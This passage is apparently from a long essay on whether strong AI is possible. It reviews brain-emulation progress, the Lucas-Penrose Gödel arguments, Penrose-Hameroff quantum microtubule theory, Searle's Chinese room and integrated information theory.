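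Turing dealt with a religious version in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The theological objection, as he called it, holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this seriously restricts God's omnipotence. He argued that God could surely give a soul to an elephant, though presumably only along with a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs, and that the same goes for a machine. People who built one would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. In both cases, Turing wrote, they would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

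Turing admitted that theological arguments did not impress him much, and he offered this reply on the believer's own terms. It succeeds on those terms, because the doctrine that thinking requires a soul doesn't imply that machines can't have one. A believer can still maintain that God would choose not to give souls to machines, but they need a reason to think they know God's intentions.

As Turing stated it, the objection also rules out thinking in animals, yet chimpanzees solve problems and make tools. Someone who accepts that chimpanzees think has to say that brains do some thinking on their own and souls do the rest, and then explain which thinking requires a soul.

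Even if souls exist, a brain emulation might be able to reproduce their effects. Suppose that a certain pattern of brain activity always causes the soul to set off certain neurons. Researchers could record the inputs and outputs, work out the rule and add it to the emulation. If the soul's effects were partly random, the emulation could use random numbers for that part. One commenter in the thread said that souls are no more essentially supernatural than radiation, which scientists had to discover and characterise.

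A soul could therefore block an emulation only if its effects followed a rule that no computer can carry out, or were neither rule-governed nor random. Penrose thinks the brain follows a non-computable rule, but he doesn't appeal to souls. Many people who believe in free will would say that human choices are neither rule-governed nor random. But Chalmers's argument requires only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and people's choices are regular enough for their friends to predict many of them.

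A soul that controlled behaviour should also leave traces, because it would make some neurons fire when the chemistry and electricity around them would not. Neuroscientists have studied individual neurons for decades without needing a soul to explain them, which is good evidence against this kind of dualism. The evidence is incomplete, because nobody has recorded all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

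One user in the thread suggested, as an idea for the story, that souls have access to a higher form of computation and attach by magic only to the unmodified children of normal human beings. This would rule out every route to strong AI, but only because the user wrote the exclusion of machines into the rule, so it gives no independent reason to believe that machines are excluded.

### How far emulation has come

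Chalmers's premise about emulation is the easiest to check against events. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress in five kinds of animal. It distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

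To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its neurons' activity, and a model that fits both. The table shows how far they had got by late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
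| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second | Holding position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Most of the brain, but rarely cell by cell | Activity of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
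| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients | No particular brain |

The worm is the most awkward case for optimists. It has only 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work. Yet BAAIWorm, a leading model from 2024, includes just 136 of them. Its simulated body has 96 muscles and crawls towards a chemical much as a real worm does. Its builders checked five representative neurons against electrical measurements and inferred the properties of the others. Real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm, none of which the model covers.

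A wiring diagram leaves out much of how neurons affect each other. In 2023 a team led by Francesco Randi stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different paths than the wiring would suggest, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

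Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predictions improved with more data, and the group estimated from the rate of improvement that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The failure so far to emulate a worm is weak evidence of a barrier in principle. An essay on the website State of Brain Emulation 2025 imagines sceptics asking how anyone can hope to emulate something bigger when there is "still no convincing digital worm". That's a fair question, but researchers can name much of the data they are missing, and until recently they had no way to collect it. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

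The worm does count against the idea that people could copy a brain without understanding it. Anyone copying a brain has to decide which details to include, and nobody yet knows whether a copy needs particular proteins, or the glial cells that surround and support neurons. An atom-by-atom copy would avoid this choice, but nobody can make one.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Its connectome has more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, and correcting the computer's tracing took 33 person-years. Models based on this wiring have correctly predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Wiring therefore seems to carry much of the information in at least some brains, even though we can't tell from it how strongly one neuron affects another. The worm may be unusually hard to model for its size because it relies heavily on signals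 that don't travel along the wiring.

For mammals, the obstacles are mostly scale and access. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The proofreading estimate may already be too high, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work.

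Recording is harder to scale up than mapping. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and spend years slicing and imaging it, but they have to record neurons in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines what it does, then using this to infer the activity of neurons in larger brains from scans. Copying a human brain this way would depend on an inference that nobody has yet shown to work for a whole brain of any size.

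Supercomputers have already simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but these simulations test the hardware and do not reproduce anyone's brain. The New Atlantis post made a similar point in 2009 about an IBM simulation that news reports compared to a cat's brain. The researchers could have simplified each neuron further, fitted in more of them, and called the result "ape-scale" or "human-scale", but that label would have been no more meaningful than the comparison to a cat.

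According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now think that a human brain will eventually be emulated, probably in a few decades. The institute, an American centre for brain research, has a stake in the subject, and one of its scientists helped write the 2025 report. This estimate is well within the centuries that Chalmers allows, but the field's earlier plans are a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union later pursued related goals in its Human Brain Project, with about €1 billion over ten years. The work produced useful tools and data, but several of Blue Brain's goals proved harder to reach than its founders had expected.

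## Minds that no algorithm could match

If brains use physics that no computer can reproduce, a brain emulation will fail however good the scans are. Such a principle would clearly be selective, because brains would have the special physics and computers would not. Roger Penrose has defended one since *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argues from a theorem in logic that human mathematicians do something no computer can do, and then looks for a physical process in the brain that could explain it.

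### Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

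Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any such system F, he could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F did prove it. Checking a proof takes only routine arithmetic, so F could also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. That is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). This is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

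F can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. If it could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

When a formal system cannot prove its own consistency, another system may be able to prove it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of the standard axioms of arithmetic, whose consistency follows from a stronger set of axioms. The stronger set cannot prove its own consistency, but a still stronger set can prove it, and so on without end.

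### The argument from Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought the theorem showed that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine captures all of a mathematician's mathematical reasoning. It has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
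2. The mathematician works out the Gödel sentence G(F) and sees that it is true.
3. F cannot prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce it as true.
4. The mathematician can do something the machine can't, so the machine did not capture all of the mathematician's reasoning after all.

Penrose used much the same argument in 1989, and again at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Giving the machine G(F) as an extra axiom produces a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine with a rule for adding one Gödel sentence after another has a further sentence it cannot prove, because the rule is part of the machine.

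Turing had considered this kind of objection in 1950. He replied that people often get answers wrong too, and that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas answered that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior. If someone proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, one thing the mind can do that the machine can't is enough to refute the proposal.

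Lucas is right about the logic, but his concessions make his conclusion much less of a threat to strong AI. He concedes that the question the machine cannot answer is rather trivial. He also accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no single machine could simulate all of it. A machine that could do everything people do except recognise its own Gödel sentence would still have the general intellectual ability of a human. *Philosophical Foundations* adds that people behaved intelligently for thousands of years before they invented mathematics.

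People also cannot consistently assert some true sentences about themselves. Russell and Norvig give the example "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this sentence is true". If Lucas asserted it, he would contradict himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can say so consistently, but nobody thinks Lucas is less intelligent because he cannot.

Penrose takes the argument to show that human understanding in general, not just our grasp of one odd sentence, is not computation. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) gives as an example of understanding a set of chess problems that almost perfectly separated people from the computers of the time. But perfect chess is computable, so failing one of these problems shows only that a program is weak or slow.

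### Knowing that F is consistent

Critics most often attack the step where the mathematician sees that G(F) is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional itself. To go further than F and conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent.

Mathematicians have good reason to trust the standard axioms of arithmetic, which they understand well and have used for over a century without finding a contradiction. But F has to capture everything the mathematician could ever work out. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that such a system might be as complex as the brain itself, and that we have no reason to think we could tell whether it was consistent. As Gödel's theorems predict, a mathematician who is a machine of this kind would be able to see that G(F) is true if F is consistent,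 but unable to see that F is consistent.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made the related objection that people might never understand their own system well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They probably could, since there is a standard procedure for writing the sentence, but writing it down would not show whether it is true.

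Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that mathematicians could inspect F piece by piece, recognising each axiom as true and relying on no rule of inference they found dubious. Chalmers answers that F could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no", rather than anything like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the simulation. A person can reason reliably with a process they can't check, as everyone presumably does with their own neurons.

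Lucas also argues that people can know they are consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replies that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, unlike people.

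This shows that people don't behave like a system that derives everything it can from a contradiction, but their beliefs could still contain one that goes unnoticed for a long time. Lucas himself mentions that the everyday conception of sets turned out to be inconsistent. Careful mathematicians also make mistakes that other careful mathematicians miss. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was widely accepted until Percy Heawood found a flaw eleven years later.

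Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make errors, but his argument is about what people could perceive in principle if every mistake were corrected. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too. That warning may be a good reason to believe in an ideal of correct proof, but strong AI only has to match real people, who fall short of the ideal. In the formal version that Koellner examines, the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. No brain can do that, so a proof that no computer matches the ideal mind would not show that brains can do anything computers can't.

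### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the human mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. An absolutely unsolvable problem is one that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle.

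Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that people could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement the machine never produces. People could never prove that statement, and they could not disprove it either because it is true, so it is absolutely unsolvable. If there are no absolutely unsolvable statements, then no machine can match the human mind.

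Koellner shows that this either-or conclusion can be proved rigorously once proof and truth are set out precisely. He also reports results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showing that, on the same assumptions, nobody can prove the half Lucas wanted. The assumptions are generous to Lucas, and Koellner takes them to include everything Lucas's side relies on.

Gödel explicitly allowed that a machine equivalent to the human mathematical mind might exist. People might even come across one, though they could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Training might therefore lead to such a machine, since developers do not need to understand or verify the reasoning of the system they end up with.

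Penrose finds such a machine far-fetched, though not logically impossible. It would have to handle very subtle mathematics correctly, and he doubts that natural selection could have produced it, because such mathematics was no use to our ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-computable ability to understand. But a general ability that was computable would explain just as well why people are good at mathematics their ancestors never needed.

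### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which avoids the need to inspect F. Write F′ for the system F with the added statement "I am F", where being F means that F captures all of one's methods of mathematical proof. In outline, a mathematician reasons like this:

1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths, so F is sound.
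2. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
3. It follows that the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. Anything that I can derive in this way, F′ should be able to prove.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier ones, since the mathematician doesn't have to examine F or find out which system they are. He thinks the flaw is in the first step, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction.

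A reasoner can see that believing a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence" would lead to a contradiction, where believing means accepting with complete certainty. If the reasoner is certain of never falling into contradiction, they can conclude that they don't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so they have now proved it and do believe it. The same would happen to a soul that could do arithmetic and reflect on its own beliefs. Since the contradiction arises whether or not the mind is assumed to be a machine, Penrose cannot use it to reject that assumption.

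Penrose replied that the paradox goes away if the reasoner judges only claims that a particular Turing machine will never stop. He imagines a being that judges every such claim correctly. It can trust itself without contradiction because "I do not believe this sentence" is not such a claim, so the being never has to judge it.

The example shows that some self-trusting reasoners are possible, but this is not enough for the argument, which also needs the mathematician to reason about statements such as "I am F" and "F′ is sound", which are not claims about whether a Turing machine stops. Logicians who tried to make the argument precise ran into this kind of difficulty. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that it seems to rely on unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which makes its premises inconsistent. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that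 no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. It does find a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only by exploiting a feature it calls pathological.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) builds a system designed to accommodate the argument and finds that the argument is invalid in it. The system proves Gödel's either-or conclusion but can neither prove nor refute either half. So logic leaves open the possibility that minds surpass machines, and showing that they do will require evidence from outside logic.

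### Gravity and microtubules

Penrose has both physical and logical reasons for his proposal. In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. When someone measures its position, they find it in one place. Physicists call this change collapse, and they disagree about whether it is a real physical event. Penrose thinks it is, and that gravity causes it.

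In his account, an object in a superposition of two locations is also in a superposition of two gravitational fields, and this state is unstable. The superposition lasts for roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a very small number that sets the scale of quantum effects, and E measures how much the two gravitational fields differ. More massive objects have a larger E, so their superpositions collapse sooner. A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would stay in superposition for a little under a tenth of a second, and one ten times as wide for about a millionth of a second.

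Little in known physics supports Penrose's view, because ordinary computers can approximate quantum systems, however slowly, and can use random numbers for chance outcomes. He needs the outcome of quantum collapse to be neither random nor computable, and he says the theory that would explain this is still missing.

Penrose also needs a place in the brain where the collapse could happen. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, proposed microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for moving material. In their joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), tubulin molecules enter superpositions that spread through many neurons and then collapse together, producing moments of consciousness. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose estimated that about a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second, and 20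 billion after 25 milliseconds.

Penrose acknowledged at the time that the biological requirements were demanding. The superpositions would have to extend across microtubules in a great many separate neurons, and there was no direct evidence that they did. One theoretical study suggested that only microtubules with a particular arrangement of tubulin could process information as Hameroff proposed, and other work indicated that many microtubules, perhaps most, have a different arrangement. Penrose answered the question of why livers aren't conscious by saying that microtubules in neurons are more stable than those in other cells, lie parallel to one another, and seem to be more plentiful.

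### Looking for quantum effects in the brain

Superpositions are hard to sustain in a warm, wet brain. When surrounding molecules interact with a superposition, its parts stop behaving as a single quantum state, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this would take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule's superposition would decohere at least ten billion times too quickly to play a part in them.

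Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs, with superpositions spread over much larger distances. They calculated that the superpositions in their own model would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that layers of charged particles and ordered water around the microtubules might extend this about a thousandfold, into the range the theory needs. Tegmark's estimate therefore does not conclusively refute Orch OR, but the corrected figure is still far short of 25 milliseconds, and closing the gap depends on shielding that nobody has demonstrated in a living neuron.

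Other experiments look for the collapse itself. In a version of the theory that the physicist Lajos Diósi developed before Penrose, collapse gives particles small random kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. The shorter the distance over which each particle's mass is smeared out, the more radiation there should be. In the simplest version of the theory, this distance is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres for the detector's crystal. The team's 2021 results rule that version out, because they require a distance of at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. In 2025 the team running XENONnT, a dark-matter detector in the same laboratory, reported a limit about five times stronger.

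Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, concluded in 2022 that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on this simplest version. Penrose responded to the Gran Sasso result by saying that collapse need not produce radiation in his own approach. If so, the result does not refute his approach, but he still needs a testable prediction.

Anaesthetics might provide a link between microtubules and consciousness, since they switch consciousness off while much of the brain's other activity continues. In a study published in 2023, Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues excited microtubules with ultraviolet light and measured how far the energy travelled between amino acids. It spread about 6.6 nanometres, farther than a standard theory predicts, and the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin unit,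 and Orch OR needs quantum states that span many neurons.

In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules give off absorbed ultraviolet light more efficiently than separate tubulins do. They attributed this to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light collectively. The effect survived at ordinary temperatures. But Penrose had already considered a theoretical proposal for superradiance in microtubules in his 1996 reply, and warned that it might not be enough because his theory required a stronger kind of quantum coherence.

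The same year, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, which the team judged by when they stopped turning themselves upright. The result suggests that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules, and Wiest argued in a 2025 review that findings like this support a quantum theory of consciousness. But microtubules also carry supplies around neurons, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to an anaesthetic without any quantum effects.

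Even if microtubules hold large quantum states, Penrose would also have to show that gravity collapses the states, that the outcomes are non-computable, and that the brain uses them to think. None of these experiments measured anything non-computable, and it is hard to see how one could. Any finite list of results is computable, because a program can contain the list. Physicists would instead need a well-tested theory that implied the outcomes were non-computable, and Penrose doesn't have one yet.

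### Brains that nobody could copy

Scott Aaronson has suggested another way quantum physics might distinguish brains from computers, using only laws that physicists already accept. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) starts from the no-cloning theorem, which shows that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

To prove this, suppose a device copies a quantum bit perfectly when it is in state 0 and when it is in state 1, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. Quantum theory is linear, so what the device does to a superposition follows from what it does to each part. If the input is an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the output must be a superposition of 00 and 11. But two separate copies of the input would be a superposition of 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the device has linked the two bits instead of copying the original.

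Aaronson speculates that brains may be sensitive to quantum states of this kind. Some particles might carry states, which he calls "freebits", that have survived since the early universe. If one of them affected whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opened, the brain could amplify the effect until it changed a decision. Nobody could measure the state beforehand without disturbing it, or copy it into a second brain. There might not even be a correct probability for what the person would do. Aaronson thinks this possibility is worth taking seriously, mainly because it bears on free will and personal identity.

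If he is right, nobody could perfectly copy a particular person or build a machine that reliably predicted everything that person would do. This would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to survive as an upload, but it would not make strong AI impossible. A machine could use random numbers where the brain uses freebits. It would then make different choices from the original person but be no less intelligent.

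The no-cloning theorem could block an exact copy of one person's mind, but engineers could still design a mind, train one, or make an approximate emulation, because intelligence doesn't depend on copying. Every child grows a working brain without duplicating anyone else's quantum state, and adults can still do arithmetic even though the exact state of their brains changes constantly.

### A device with the same physics

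Penrose's principle would block much more than Aaronson's. If thinking depends on a non-computable process, no program on a digital computer can fully reproduce it, whether engineers write the program, train it, evolve it by blind search or copy it from a scanned brain. Programs could still imitate much of what people do, as Lucas accepted, so the case against strong AI depends on the claim that ordinary human abilities need the non-computable process.

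The principle still allows for an artificial device that is not a digital computer, as Chalmers suggests. Penrose accepts this in *Shadows of the Mind*, where he says he is not arguing against an intelligent device that uses the same kind of physical action as the brain and does not run purely on computation.

Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine, whatever it looked like. If strong AI is defined by ability, the builders would have achieved it.

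Engineers might not need Penrose's missing theory. If the process takes place in microtubules, they could grow neurons in new arrangements, or put microtubules into an electronic device, and test what works. They could do without the biological parts only if other materials can support the process.

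## Minds that only some materials can have

Penrose thinks no computer could do everything a brain does. The American philosopher John Searle was willing to suppose that one could, but argued that it would still have no mind. In his view, having a mind depends on what a thing physically is, so strong AI in his sense cannot come from programming alone, however capable the program is.

### The Chinese room

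Searle (1980) made the case with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* and retold it in a later chapter, *Can Computers Think?*. Someone who reads English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English that identifies the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and the person follows the rules and passes others back. The person doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions and that the outgoing ones are answers as good as a native speaker's.

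The person does what a computer does when it runs a program, and still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the person lacks. He also sets out the argument in four premises:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. (Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and semantics is what they mean.)
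3. Computer programs are entirely defined by their syntax.
4. Minds have semantic contents. A thought about Kansas City is about Kansas City.

The last three premises imply that no program is enough, by itself, to give a system a mind. From this and the first premise, Searle infers that brains must cause minds by some means other than just running a program. Anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's.

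Searle's opponents are functionalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, not by the material that plays those roles. They can accept that a program written on paper is only syntax. But a computer running the program is a physical object whose states cause one another, and a functionalist may think that the right pattern of causes gives symbols their meaning. Searle needs the second premise to cover running programs as well as written ones, and the Chinese room is meant to persuade us that it does.

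He also doesn't say what the brain's causal powers are, so nobody can test whether a material has them, just as chemists couldn't test for the vital force.

### Replies to the room

The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the system, like the person, has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings. In 1980 he also imagined the person memorising the rule book and doing all the work in their head. The whole system is then inside the person, who still understands no Chinese.

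This answer assumes that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside the person does. A defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised rules produce a second mind in the same head. If someone asked in Chinese for a name and an age, the answers might differ greatly from the person's answers in English. The person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out a second mind, though the thought experiment doesn't show that there is one.

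Another reply puts the program in a robot, so that its symbols have causal connections to the world. Searle imagines himself as the computer in the robot's skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives a symbol but doesn't know that it came from a camera or has anything to do with hamburgers.

In a third reply, the one closest to brain emulation, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by replacing the rule book with a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and the person opens and closes the valves. He thought it obvious that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that the program copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states. Someone who already thinks the pattern is what matters for understanding won't find it obvious that the system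 of pipes doesn't understand Chinese.

### Storms and sums

Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and the reply that simulated addition is still addition, can both be right. As Anil Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), a simulation of something is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is sufficient for addition but not for a storm, which has to contain water. The two sides disagree about whether it is sufficient for consciousness.

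Some people answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a person inside the simulation. Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, points out that this already assumes a simulated person can feel anything.

Seth treats intelligence differently, as broadly about what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence.

### Integrated information

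Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, specifies the physical property that a mind is supposed to need. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the property as neither computational nor distinctively biological. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the current version, which starts from features that its supporters believe every experience has, such as being a single whole. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a whole, meaning that its parts affect one another in ways that the parts taken separately could not account for.

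The measure of this is called phi. For example, two lamps might update once a second, each taking the state the other has just had. Anyone who knows the pair's present state can work out its previous and next states. The pair is integrated because cutting the wires between the lamps would make this impossible, as a lamp's own state gives no information about what that lamp will do next.

If only one wire is reconnected, the second lamp copies the first, but nothing in the pair affects the first. To calculate phi, the theorist finds the division of the system that makes the least difference. Cutting the second lamp's influence on the first makes no difference, because there is none, so the pair's phi is zero. Phi is also zero for any other system in which influence runs only one way.

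The measure in the example, φₛ, determines which sets of parts are conscious. A set is conscious, and is called a "complex", if its φₛ is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. A second measure, Φ, adds up the causal relations within a complex and represents how much consciousness it has.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory to compare a small system with a computer simulating it. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The simulated system has four units, each either on or off, and forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer has 117 units and takes eight updates to work out each of the simulated system's steps, but it reproduces that system's sequence of states indefinitely.

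Because of its wiring, the computer as a whole has a φ of exactly zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Four of its units store the simulated states of the target's units, but they send these states to a shared component rather than acting on one another as the originals do. The component looks up the next state in a stored table of rules, and the result waits in a buffer until a clock lets the computer update the stored states. Almost all influence passes through a few bottlenecks like these, so the computer can be divided in places without losing anything that makes it a whole.

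Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a target with a different internal organisation. The new target had a different causal structure, but the computer's stayed much the same, since simulating a new target mainly requires a new table. They argue that a bigger computer of this design would break up in the same way, whatever it was simulating. They conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experiences.

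*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that David Chalmers has asked why the theory doesn't find the target's structure in the computer at a coarser level of description. The theory allows a group of small parts to count as one large unit. But Marshall and colleagues reply that each large unit must itself be integrated, and that the relevant groups in the computer are not. The theory's conclusion about computers therefore depends partly on a rule about what counts as a unit, which is much less obvious than the claim that experience is unified.

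### Is the theory scientific?

The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, report that the response is varied and widespread in people who are awake, but local and stereotyped in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Doctors can use a measure based on this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. But the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably some rival theories too. The experiments also tested only brains, so they don't show whether the theory is right about computers.

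Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The work on the 117-unit computer used an idealised model of separate units that update in steps. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for real matter, and that the theory would have to be rewritten in terms of continuous fields to fit modern physics. The calculation becomes exponentially harder as units are added, so researchers can do it exactly only for very small networks, or for designs with bottlenecks that make it easier.

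A more basic objection is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Many brain circuits contain loops, in which a neuron's output comes back to affect it. In principle, engineers could replace a network with loops with a larger one that sends signals only forwards and gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any finite stretch of time. The replacement would have zero phi even if the original had a high phi. Both networks would produce identical reports about their experiences, so the critics say no experiment could show that the theory was right to treat them differently.

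In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) replies that the critics leave out first-person experience. Healthy adults know they are conscious, which gives their reports support that the unfolded network's reports would lack. That is a reasonable basis for testing the theory on people, but nobody can check a computer's experience from the inside.

In 2014 Scott Aaronson calculated that a large grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, even if it did nothing interesting. He rejected the theory because it implies that such a grid would be conscious, an implication Tononi accepted. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience, and critics and supporters continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory that has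 led to a useful clinical test, but the part that rules out conscious computers has almost no independent support.

### Biological naturalism

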